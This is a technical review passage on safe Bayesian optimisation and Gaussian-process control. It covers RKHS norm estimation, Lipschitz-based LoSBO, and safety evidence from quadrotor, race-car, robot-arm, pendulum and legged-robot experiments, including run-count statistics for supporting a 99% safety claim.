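In the simulations, the algorithm still did better than SafeOpt with a guessed norm bound B. On a one-dimensional function of norm 5, SafeOpt did not find the optimum in the available trials with B = 25, and it tried unsafe settings with B = 1. The algorithm found the optimum without a safety violation. It also stayed safe and improved performance on six simulated control tasks, from a cart-pole to a four-legged walker with eight adjustable parameters, and on a physical pendulum.

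This success also comes partly from estimating separate norms on small cubes around each measurement. A function's norm on a part of the domain is never larger than its norm on the whole, so a steep region far away no longer holds back exploration. Each cube can also have its own fine grid, which makes problems with more parameters manageable. However, each cube needs its own norm estimate, which adds another chance of failure.

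### Extrapolating the norm from denser grids

In a May 2026 paper, Wenzel and colleagues replace the random functions with an assumption about smoothness. They also need exact function values at any input they choose. Their method therefore can't be applied to an unknown machine with noisy sensors, but it suits a function that a computer can evaluate, such as the output of a slow predictive controller that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation.

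The method works for kernels of finite smoothness, such as Matérn kernels. It assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than RKHS membership requires, but the user does not need to know by how much. Wenzel and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the norm of the hidden part shrinks at least as fast as some power of h, where h is the largest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. This effect is called superconvergence.

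Their first algorithm interpolates the function on a series of ever denser grids and records the squared norm of each interpolant. It then fits the curve c − c'hᵇ to these values, where h is the grid spacing and c, c' and b are free parameters. The curve equals c at h = 0, so √c is the estimate of the function's norm. The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It measures how much each refinement changes the interpolant, fits a power of h to these changes, and sums the changes that the fit predicts for all further refinements.

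They tested both with up to 513 grid points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. The table shows some of the results for which they could also calculate the true norm.

| Function and kernel | True norm | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| x², Matérn ν = 1/2 | 1.59164 | 1.59172 | 1.59188 |
| x², Matérn ν = 3/2 | 3.23006 | 3.23019 | 3.23043 |
| sin(2πx), Matérn ν = 1/2 | 4.49880 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 |
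| sin(2πx), Matérn ν = 3/2 | 21.19207 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 |

The estimates are very close. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but its value in the third row is too low by 0.00007. That difference would hardly matter in practice, but it confirms that the result is an estimate rather than a proved bound.

A function with a feature finer than the grid would cause a much larger error. For example, adding a triangular spike of height 0.1 to x² between two neighbouring points of the 513-point grid raises the norm under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 from 1.59 to about 2.8. The function values on the grid do not change, so both algorithms return the same numbers as before. The smoothness assumption allows the spike because it limits how fast the hidden part eventually shrinks, not how fine the grid must be before this begins. Wenzel and colleagues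 make a similar reservation, comparing their method to using the normal distribution for averages of finitely many values, even though the central limit theorem is exact only in the limit.

In a control example, the predictive controller of a simulated chemical reactor had an estimated norm of 46.0. With that norm, the error bound for an approximation from 50 random points held at all 10,000 points of a test grid. This is stronger evidence for the approximation than for the norm estimate, because the bound covers the worst function of that norm and could hold for this controller even if the estimate were too low. The method needs dense grids, which currently limits it to functions with few inputs.

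### Safety from a slope limit instead of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues take a different approach and remove the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), tunes the same kind of setting as SafeOpt, with a performance f(x) that must not fall below zero. It needs a Lipschitz constant L for f and a hard limit E on the measurement error. A setting x' is safe if some earlier trial at a setting x gave a measurement y with

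y − E − L·|x − x'| ≥ 0.

The true performance at x is at least y − E, and between x and x' it can fall by at most L·|x − x'|, so f(x') is at least the left-hand side. If the initial settings are safe and L and E are right, every trial is safe with certainty.

The GP now affects only which safe setting is tried next. A wrong kernel, a fitted lengthscale or a poor β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. The engineer may change β during the run.

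In simulations, Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2 on the same 100 functions of norm 10. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, but they set E to 0.02. This prevents needless emergency stops, which could occur with E = 0.01 if noise pushed the reading for a barely safe setting below zero.

| | SafeOpt, β = 2 | Real-β-SafeOpt, true norm | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average | 3.95% | 0 | 0 |
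| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 30.40% | 0.018% |
| Final performance (100% = optimum) | 88.75% | 82.45% | 90.90% |

LoSBO's zero violations are not evidence about real machines, because the experimenters set L by measuring the steepest slope of each function and adding 10%, and the theorem rules out violations when L and E are correct. The other two rows are more informative, because they show that LoSBO can use the optimistic β = 2, which made SafeOpt unsafe, and explore better than an algorithm given the true norm.

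LoSBO is not guaranteed to find the best reachable setting. The proof that SafeOpt finds it relies on the safe set growing as the GP becomes more certain, and LoSBO's safe set does not depend on the GP's certainty. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some functions, although they did not see this in their experiments.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of candidate settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. Its safe set is a union of balls around the earlier trials, each with radius (y − E)/L, and it uses an ordinary gradient method to search each ball for the highest value of μ + βσ. On one-dimensional functions it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on test functions with two, six and ten inputs. With ten inputs, a grid with ten points per axis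 would have ten billion points.

### Where the slope limit and the noise limit come from

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that L and the noise limit are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. The objection is right about data, because the steepest slope between two measurements is only a lower bound on L, and a narrow bump between them can have any slope. In the one-observation example with E = 0.1, the controller that must keep the next state above −1.5 accepts the step to x = 1 if L is set to 2.4 or less. The function of norm 3.43 falls by 3 over that distance, so an engineer who sets L to 2 approves a step that violates the constraint.

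Engineers can reason about L because it bounds how much a small change in a setting can alter the performance, whereas the RKHS norm has no such everyday meaning. But L can be large for a controller near its stability limit. Suppose a system multiplies its state by a at every step, starts at 1 and must be within 2 of zero after 1,000 steps. The final state changes with a at a rate of 0.04 at a = 0.99, 1,000 at a = 1 and about 2,000 at the edge of the safe region, where a is 1.0007. LoSBO therefore needs L = 2,000, and a trial at a = 0.99 certifies nothing beyond 0.991. LoSBO can still reach the edge, but only in many small steps.

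The noise limit is easier to relax, because LoSBO fails only if a reading is too high by more than E. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and E = 0.33, the probability of such an error is about 0.0005 per trial and at most 1% over 20 trials. The certificate is then probabilistic again, but it doesn't depend on a kernel or a norm bound.

LoSBO certifies settings whose performance an engineer can measure directly. It does not replace the error bounds on a dynamics model that the predictive and tracking controllers need. Wenzel and colleagues point out that replacing the norm bound with slope limits has to be done separately for each method and gives up much of the existing kernel theory.

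## Robot experiments with learned dynamics models

Experiments on a real robot show only whether it broke a constraint and how well it performed, because nobody can compare the model's error band with the true function. Engineers have tested GP models under safety constraints on a quadrotor, ground robots, race cars and an industrial arm, mostly between 2014 and 2019. In two trials from 2026, a small race car improved its driving policy while it drove, but it used neural networks instead of a GP.

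### Trials with Gaussian processes, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues used a GP to learn the disturbance on a quadrotor, the part of its acceleration that a simple model leaves out. The GP's error bars gave a range of possible disturbances at each state. They then used reachability analysis to compute the set of states from which some input keeps the vehicle within its limits for every disturbance in that range. A learning algorithm could apply any input inside this set, and a safety controller took over at the edge.

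The 2019 version by Fisac and colleagues also checked the range against new measurements during flight and became more cautious when the two did not match. The quadrotor learned a controller by trial and error without crashing. When the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance in mid-flight, the quadrotor retreated. The theorems in the earlier sections do not cover such a disturbance, because they assume that g never changes.

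In 2016, Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot drove a 900 kg robot off-road for more than 5 km at up to 2 metres per second. Their GP learned from earlier drives how the robot's motion differed from a simple model. The controller kept the predicted position at least three standard deviations inside the path limits. The robot drove cautiously on the first trials and faster once data from those trials had reduced the model's uncertainty.

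Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger tested their cautious predictive controller on remote-controlled miniature race cars, using a GP to predict the errors of a nominal car model. It improved both performance and safety compared with the same kind of controller without the GP. In 2019, Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues applied the approach to a full-size race car and reduced its lap times by 10%. To keep the computation fast, their GP stored only 300 data points and replaced old points with more informative ones as the car drove. The self-normalised bound does not cover replacing data points in this way.

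In 2019, Helwa, Heins and Schoellig tested a tracking controller on a physical six-joint industrial arm. Their GP predicted the difference between the commanded and actual acceleration, and they multiplied its uncertainty by 3 to set an error limit for the feedback controller. Beckers and colleagues designed a tracking controller with a similar purpose but tested it only in simulation.

Scampicchio and colleagues note many successful applications of GP-based predictive control, but say that its theory still has many open questions. Those applications used confidence multipliers that nobody had proved valid.

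### The multiplier the theorem would have required

The multiplier that Beckers and colleagues prove shows why an engineer would choose 3 instead. For n joints, m data points and a required probability p that the bound holds for all joints, their formula is

β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³((m + 1)/(1 − p^(1/n))),

where γ is the maximum information gain. Their simulated arm had two joints and 576 data points. With p = 0.99 and an information gain of 10, β comes to about 2,200. Even an information gain of 1 gives about 690. A controller that allowed for errors this large would treat the GP as useless.

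Most of that size comes from the 2010 theorem behind the formula. With B = 2, the same information gain, and λ equal to the noise variance, the self-normalised bound gives a β of only about 7.5. A tracking controller could work with that value, but its error limit would be 2.5 times as wide as with the usual 3, and engineers would still need to know B.

### A race car that starts from a safe policy

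Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, trained a remote-controlled race car directly on the physical track. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The penalty for hitting a tyre equalled the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so doubling the speed quadrupled the penalty. Leaving the arena also incurred a penalty.

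The car began with a cautious policy trained in a simulator. A second policy then learned from the real drives, under a rule that decides at every step which of the two may act:

1. Add up the cost so far in this episode.
2. Predict, pessimistically, the further cost if the car takes the action that the new policy proposes and follows the cautious policy from then on.
3. If the sum is below the budget, take the proposed action. Otherwise let the cautious policy act.

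Over five training runs, the final reward was roughly twice that of the cautious policy, and the reported cost stayed within the budget throughout. In another five runs, the starting policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions of the real car instead of the simulator. These transitions cover about seven minutes of driving at 60 per second. The car again improved, and the reported cost stayed within the budget.

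These predictions come from an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task, whose disagreement replaces σ. An ensemble can't provide everything the safety theorem assumes. The theorem requires that the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant and an RKHS norm of at most a known B, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the model's error band contains the true dynamics with high probability.

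The theorem also fixes how pessimistic the prediction must be. The model's uncertainty is multiplied by a weight and added to the predicted cost of each step. The weight is about 7,200 if no step can cost more than 1, the kernel's amplitude is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the state has seven components, β is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add about 7 to the predicted cost of each step, and the cautious policy would almost always stay in control. In simulations, Wendl and colleagues treated the weight as an adjustable setting. Larger values kept the cost within the budget more reliably, and smaller ones gave better performance.

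### A gap in the switching rule

Even with perfect predictions, the rule can allow an expected cost above the budget. The theorem limits the expected cost of a whole episode, but the rule does not count earlier risks that turned out well. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cautious policy has zero cost. Passing close to a tyre has a cost of 18 with probability one half and zero otherwise, so its expected cost is 9 and the rule allows it. If the car gets through, its cost so far is still zero, so the rule allows a second pass.

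A car that tries a second pass whenever the first succeeds has an expected cost of 9 + ½ · 9 = 13.5. As the number of allowed attempts grows, the expected cost approaches 18. Discounting would lower these figures slightly. One remedy is to charge the expected extra cost of each risky action to the budget when the car takes it, whatever happens afterwards. The first pass would use up 9 of the 10, leaving too little for a second.

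The race car may still have stayed within its budget, but that has to be judged from the recorded costs alone, because the theorem would not guarantee it even if all its assumptions held.

### The same task with five models at once

In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues used the same set-up to test their rule that a policy must satisfy the constraint under every sampled model. They first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The budget of 15 permitted light contact with the tyres but not hard collisions.

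The car earned more reward than its starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget. A second version, trained from the same starting models for comparison, had to satisfy the constraint only for the average of the five predictions, and its costs during training were higher. This comparison is better evidence about the method than the absence of violations, because the car, the task and the starting point were the same, though it rests on three runs per version.

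Here too an ensemble replaced the GP, and Vignola and colleagues call this version a heuristic that their theorems do not cover. The first of their two reasons for the change is computing time. For an exact GP, the number of operations per uncertainty estimate grows with the square of the number of data points, so 25,000 points take about 7,000 times as many operations as the 300 points on the full-size race car.

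The second reason is that the motors respond late and the motion-capture system reports the car's position late, so the next measurement depends on earlier control inputs as well as the current one. This violates the form of dynamics that all the theorems assume. As a partial remedy, Vignola and colleagues gave the model the last five measurements and control inputs, which cover about 83 milliseconds. This roughly restores the assumption if the delays are shorter than that, but it increases the number of model inputs from nine to 45.

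With 45 inputs, the sampling theorem would be very hard to use even with a GP. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the known bound on the small-ball exponent φ grows like (1/ε)^(45/2.5), or (1/ε)¹⁸. Halving the tolerance ε therefore multiplies the bound by about 260,000, and the number of draws grows exponentially with φ.

The experiment also used far fewer models than the theorem requires. Suppose the five networks were draws from a GP prior of amplitude 1, the state had seven components and δ were 0.01. Even if the tolerance were so loose that φ vanished, five draws would be enough only for a norm bound B below 0.38. The formula requires 151 draws for B = 1 and about 5.5 million for B = 2.

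### What "within the budget" means on hardware

Both teams plot the mean cost over their runs with its standard error. The mean can stay below the limit even when one run exceeds it. For example, if three runs have costs of 5, 5 and 30 in the same episode, their mean is 13.3, which is below the limit of 15, although the wide error bar would be a warning.

It is also hard to tell whether a policy meets the constraint, because the constraint limits expected cost. Vignola and colleagues ran each policy on the car for one episode before updating the models. A single episode's cost, whether 5 or 20, does not prove whether the policy's expected cost is above or below 15. Wendl and colleagues averaged 128 trajectories to estimate a cost in most of their simulations, but driving a physical car that many times per policy would take longer than the learning itself.

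An engineer who cares about each collision should therefore look at the figure for the worst episode of any run, which neither theorem bounds, rather than the average.

### Which conditions each experiment met

A safety theorem applies to a robot only if all its conditions hold. The table covers four of them: a proved β, a justification for the norm bound or the prior, a multi-step prediction that contains the true trajectory whenever the error band is correct, and a starting set or policy verified to be safe.

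| Experiment | Proved β | Justified norm or prior | Sound multi-step prediction | Verified safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with reachability analysis, 2014 and 2019 | No, separate limits at each state | No, standard kernel | Yes, if the disturbance range is right | Computed, for an assumed disturbance range |
| Off-road robot, 2016 | No, 3 | No | No, normal approximation | No |
| Miniature and full-size race cars | No | No | No, linearised | No |
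| Industrial arm, 2019 | No, 3 | No | Not needed for tracking | Not needed if the error limit holds everywhere |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car, 2026 | No, ensemble | No | No, learned cost prediction | Tried on the car, not proved |
| Vignola and colleagues, race car, 2026 | No, ensemble | No | No, five networks | Tried on the car, not proved |

None of the experiments met either of the first two of the four conditions. The quadrotor experiment came closest to meeting all four, because reachability analysis properly handles many time steps and leaves only the disturbance range in doubt. This analysis needs a grid over the states, and it was practical here because it could use a simple model with few state variables.

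Meeting the assumptions in the two right-hand columns takes engineering effort, and earlier sections describe ways to do it. The assumption in the second column is harder to meet because data cannot supply an upper bound on the norm, as the previous section explained. Real machines also break assumptions that the table leaves out. For instance, Scampicchio and colleagues mention that mechanical stress can change a robot arm's dynamics over time.

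### How many runs would support 99%

An experiment could in principle support a 99% safety claim without any theorem, by repeating the whole procedure often enough. If each run fails with probability δ, independently of the others, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, this probability must be at most 0.05 for δ = 0.01. Hence

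n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

so it takes 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the engineer needs 473 in total. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the number without a failure rises to 2,995.

A run here means a complete training run, because the certificate covers the machine's safety from the first episode to the last. Episodes within a run share data and a model, so they do not count as separate runs.

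| Runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Vignola and colleagues) | above 63% | 73% |
| 5 (Wendl and colleagues, simulator start) | above 45% | 59% |
| 10 (Wendl and colleagues, both starts) | above 26% | 35% |
| 299 | above 1% | practically zero |

The third row is too favorable because it combines two different starting policies as if they were one procedure. Even if all 225 episodes that Vignola and colleagues drove were independent runs, they would only rule out failure rates above 1.3%.

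The three runs were also not fully independent, because they all started from the same 25,000 transitions. If the model learned from those data was misleading at some corner of the track, it would have affected every run. Independent runs would require collecting new initial data for each one. They would still test only one car, which is suitable for testing a norm-based certificate but not a prior-based one.

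If the off-road robot had driven exactly 5 km without a failure, and failures occurred at random along the way, this would rule out only rates above 0.6 failures per kilometre.

For the small race car, 299 runs of 75 episodes make 22,425 episodes. At one minute each, including the time to put the car back at the start, they would take 374 hours, or nearly 16 days without a break. This is slow but possible for a small car that can survive hitting a tyre, though its own tyres and motors would wear, so the later runs would test a slightly different machine. For a robot that a single failure destroys, the test is possible only if the robot is already about as safe as the engineer hopes to show.

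A quicker test is to check the model's predictions instead of counting crashes. Each time step gives a new measurement, which should lie within βσ, plus an allowance for noise, of the posterior mean. At 60 steps per second, 299 comparisons take about five seconds. They do not replace 299 runs, because neighbouring steps are correlated and the robot visits only part of its state space. But a single measurement far outside the band shows that the kernel, the norm bound or the noise level is wrong, or that the robot has changed, and it can show this before anything breaks. The quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues ran a check of this kind in flight.

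## Robot experiments that tune controllers under safety constraints

Unlike the experiments in the previous section, controller tuning does not require a learned model of how the robot moves. The engineer fixes the form of the controller but leaves a few settings open, such as feedback gains, and a GP models how performance and safety depend on them. Each data point comes from a full run of the robot with one choice of settings, and measures how well the robot did its task and how close it came to breaking a constraint.

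This makes the learning problem much smaller. One of the robots below has a 24-dimensional state, but its GP needs only six gains and five gait parameters. Prediction errors also cannot build up over time steps, because the robot itself carries out every step. But the result holds only for the task and starting state that the engineer tested.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* allows separate safety constraints in addition to a performance threshold, and the robot measures the quantities for both in the same run. A typical constraint limits how close the robot can come to an obstacle, because a controller can follow a path well on average and still hit a wall.

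### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* presents its experiment as the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. A Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 had to move one metre in a fixed direction. The controller set the pitch angle from the position error and the velocity, each multiplied by a gain, and SafeOpt tuned these two gains. Each trial lasted five seconds. The starting gains of −0.4 and −0.4 were stable but performed poorly. The 10,000 candidate pairs, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash.

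In 30 flights, SafeOpt found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight fell below the safety threshold. The paper plots the trajectories but doesn't quantify the improvement. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the GP was most uncertain and the controller was unstable.

The threshold was meant to lie slightly below the starting performance, presumably by 5% of the starting cost. But the printed formula subtracts 95% of a negative number, which would put the starting controller just below the threshold.

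The multiplier β = 2 was chosen, but the short lengthscale of 0.05 also made the search cautious. Suppose the starting performance is known exactly and lies 5% above the threshold, which is one prior standard deviation in the paper's settings. The GP then certifies a change of at most 0.016 in either gain. If the performance were ten standard deviations above the threshold, the GP would certify a change of up to 0.087. This fits the trial, where the first few flights used nearly identical gains and later flights used gains that were further apart. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt became unsafe when the lengthscale was too long, so the lengthscale may have mattered as much as β.

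### Stopping a run before it fails

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) overcomes SafeOpt's restriction to a single connected safe region by monitoring the robot's state during each run. The robot can try settings that the GP has not certified because a backup controller takes over if the state gets too close to the edge of the known safe states.

They tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a motor-driven arm that rotates horizontally. The algorithm tuned two gains of the balancing controller in three stages:

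1. In the first 20 trials, it ran SafeOpt from the initial safe gains.
2. In the next 100, it learned from which other starting states it could keep the pendulum safe.
3. It then searched the whole range of gains, with the backup controller ready to step in.

Most trials in the third stage ended early because the backup took over. The search eventually found a second safe region, whose best controller was slightly better than the first region's best. Baumann and colleagues report that the pole never dropped in multiple runs of the whole algorithm. For comparison, they ran an optimiser that discourages but permits violations. In two runs, it found a similarly good controller in 28 and 18 trials, but with 10 and 7 failures respectively.

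Baumann and colleagues' theorem gives a formula for βₙ that contains the norm bound B, but in their experiment they set βₙ to a constant, 3. The multiplier in their formulas is √βₙ, or about 1.7, although Fiedler and colleagues list it as 3.

A generous margin probably contributed more to safety than this constant did. The pole and the arm both had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. The backup took over when the lower bound on the remaining distance fell below 1, which is 57 degrees if the distance is in radians. In that case, the GP's lower bound could have been almost 57 degrees too high without causing a violation.

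### A robot arm near a wall

GoSafe relies on a grid over the states, which is practical only for systems with few state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) replaced the grid with a list of states that the robot had visited in safe runs. If the dynamics have no hidden memory, the current state determines the rest of a run with given settings, so a robot in a listed state can switch to the settings of the earlier run and repeat the rest of it.

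The robot is rarely in exactly the same state as before, so the rule needs a margin. Let l be the GP's lower limit on the smallest distance to the wall with the backup settings, L a Lipschitz constant for how that distance depends on the starting state, and Ξ the furthest the state can move between checks. The robot may continue with the new settings only if some stored state lies within a distance d of the current one, with

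l ≥ L(d + Ξ).

Suppose l is 5 cm, L is 2 and the robot's hand moves at 0.5 metres per second. With 100 checks per second, Ξ is 0.5 cm, so the run may continue while the hand is within 2 cm of a stored state (ignoring velocity). Since l comes from the GP, a β that is too small can make the backup unsafe too.

In the hardware experiment, a seven-joint Franka arm had to follow a path close to a wall. The algorithm tuned three gains, each between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, starting from 0.6. Sukhija and colleagues ran 50 trials in each of three independent runs, and no trial was unsafe. In at least one trial, the new settings steered the arm towards the wall and the backup moved it away. The best controller set two of the gains to 1.2, the edge of the permitted range, and tracked the path better than the manufacturer's controller.

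A version of SafeOpt without a backup, run for the same number of trials, also had no violations but found a worse controller. The backup therefore helped the search, but the experiment gives no evidence that it made the search safer.

The rule treats the hand's position and velocity as the full state. A seven-joint arm can hold its hand in the same place with its joints at different angles, so these six numbers do not fully determine what happens next. Sukhija and colleagues also concede that the assumptions are hard to verify. They used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the kernel, β and the distances in the backup rule. They then kept β fixed and adjusted the kernel and distances in controlled experiments on the arm, before the 150 trials in which they counted violations.

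Their simulations show why a perfect record over 150 trials is weak evidence. In one task, 99.9% of trials were safe over 20 runs of 200 trials each, or about four unsafe trials out of 4,000. A certificate covers whole runs, and those four trials could have fallen in anywhere from one to four runs, making 5% to 20% of runs unsafe. At that rate per trial, 150 trials in a row would all be safe with probability 86%. The violations occurred in the stage that works like SafeOpt, where no backup monitors the robot. Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger β would have avoided the violations but slowed the search.

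### A four-legged robot with two gaits

In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied GoSafeOpt to a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The algorithm tuned six gains that correct the joint torques when the robot deviates from its planned motion. A trial was safe if the deviation in joint angles and speeds never exceeded a set limit. The GP also took a description of the gait as input, so that data from one gait could help tune the gains for the next.

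The robot learned to trot first and then to crawl, starting from roughly hand-tuned gains that were safe but not optimal. Widmer and colleagues mention 50 learning steps, but their learning curve runs to 100, so there were probably 50 for each gait. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and saw no safety violations. Afterwards the robot tracked its joint angles more closely, recovered from pushes and stayed upright with socks on its feet. With the initial gains, it crashed easily under such disturbances.

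In their simulations, an optimiser without safety constraints violated the limit in 4.7% of trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl. If those rates carried over to the real robot, about 19 violations would be expected in 300 trials. There were none, which is unlikely to be luck. However, this does not show that the GP bound prevented violations, because small changes around the hand-tuned gains might have been just as safe without it.

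The theorem offers little support for these trials. It gives β only up to an unspecified constant, so nobody can compute β from it. It also guarantees a near-optimal controller only after a number of trials that grows with the square of the number of candidate settings. Ten values for each of six gains make a million candidates, and the square of that is a trillion. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge the gap between theory and practice, and warn that a wrong choice for the backup can make the global search unsafe or prevent it altogether.

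### A multiplier computed from an estimated norm

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) tuned a controller for the same kind of pendulum that Baumann and colleagues used. It calculated β from a formula and took the norm bound from the estimate based on random functions described earlier. The algorithm adjusted two gains, starting from one safe pair. In the only run the paper reports, it completed 30 trials without a violation and improved the controller considerably.

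The method also does not need a separate Lipschitz constant. If the norm bound B is right, the function changes between two settings by at most B times their kernel distance, so B determines both the width of the band and how far a safe result extends to neighbouring settings. Underestimating the norm therefore weakens both safeguards, and the algorithm has no backup safeguard.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is modest. With the paper's settings, the probability of a safe run is at least 0.9 · 0.99 = 0.891, with 99% confidence in the norm estimate. A single safe run would be likely even with a method that fails one time in ten. The guarantee is weaker still for the local version used on the pendulum, because it requires 91 norm estimates, one for each of the three cubes around each of 30 data points and one for the full domain.

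The printed formula for β also has the noise error described earlier. Safety also depended on the lengthscale, which was 0.2 on the pendulum, twice the paper's default.

### Learned priors and slope limits

Some recent work tries to replace the guessed constants. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2023) learned the GP prior from data and chose it by checking its uncertainty estimates empirically. They report tuning a high-precision motion system faster while maintaining safety. Such a prior can suit a machine much better than a standard kernel, but only if the new task resembles the tasks that supplied the data.

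*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) presents CoLSafe, an algorithm that predicts the performance of a setting from a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes less computation than a GP. Its safety argument relies on a slope limit, the Lipschitz constant, which was set to 1.75, and holds only if that value is correct. The evaluation compared CoLSafe with SafeOpt on a simulated and a real Franka arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also tuned a Franka arm, but only in simulation, over 200 trials with two settings. The task was demanding because the best settings lay close to the constraint.

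*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* lists Lipschitz-based tuning of an automotive tracking controller as ongoing work, but reports no results for it.

### What kept the robots safe

All the trials in the table started from settings already known to be safe, and none reported a violation.

| Robot | Settings tuned | Trials per run | Complete runs | Multiplier | Backup |
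|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 2016 | 2 | 30 | 1 | Chosen, 2 | No |
| Furuta pendulum, 2021 | 2 | 120 plus the global search | Several | Chosen | Yes, with a wide margin |
| Franka arm, 2022 | 3 | 50 | 3 | Chosen with a simulator | Yes, in the global search |
| Four-legged robot, 2023 | 6 | Probably 100 | 3 | Heuristic, according to Fiedler and colleagues | Yes, in the global search |
| Furuta pendulum, 2025 | 2 | 30 | 1 | Formula with an estimated norm | No |

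None of the experiments shows how much of the safety came from the GP bound rather than from other sources. Separating them would require varying β on the robot, or comparing SafeOpt with a simple rule that changes the gains in small steps from the same starting point. The backup's role was clearest in the third stage of the 2021 pendulum trial, where it interrupted most runs, though an interrupted run might have ended safely without it.

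The number of complete runs is also far below the 299 that would support a 99% safety claim. Such a test is realistic, though, because tuning experiments are short. One complete run of the quadrotor experiment took 30 flights of five seconds, or two and a half minutes. Running it 299 times would take about 12.5 hours in the air, plus time to reset the vehicle and change its batteries.
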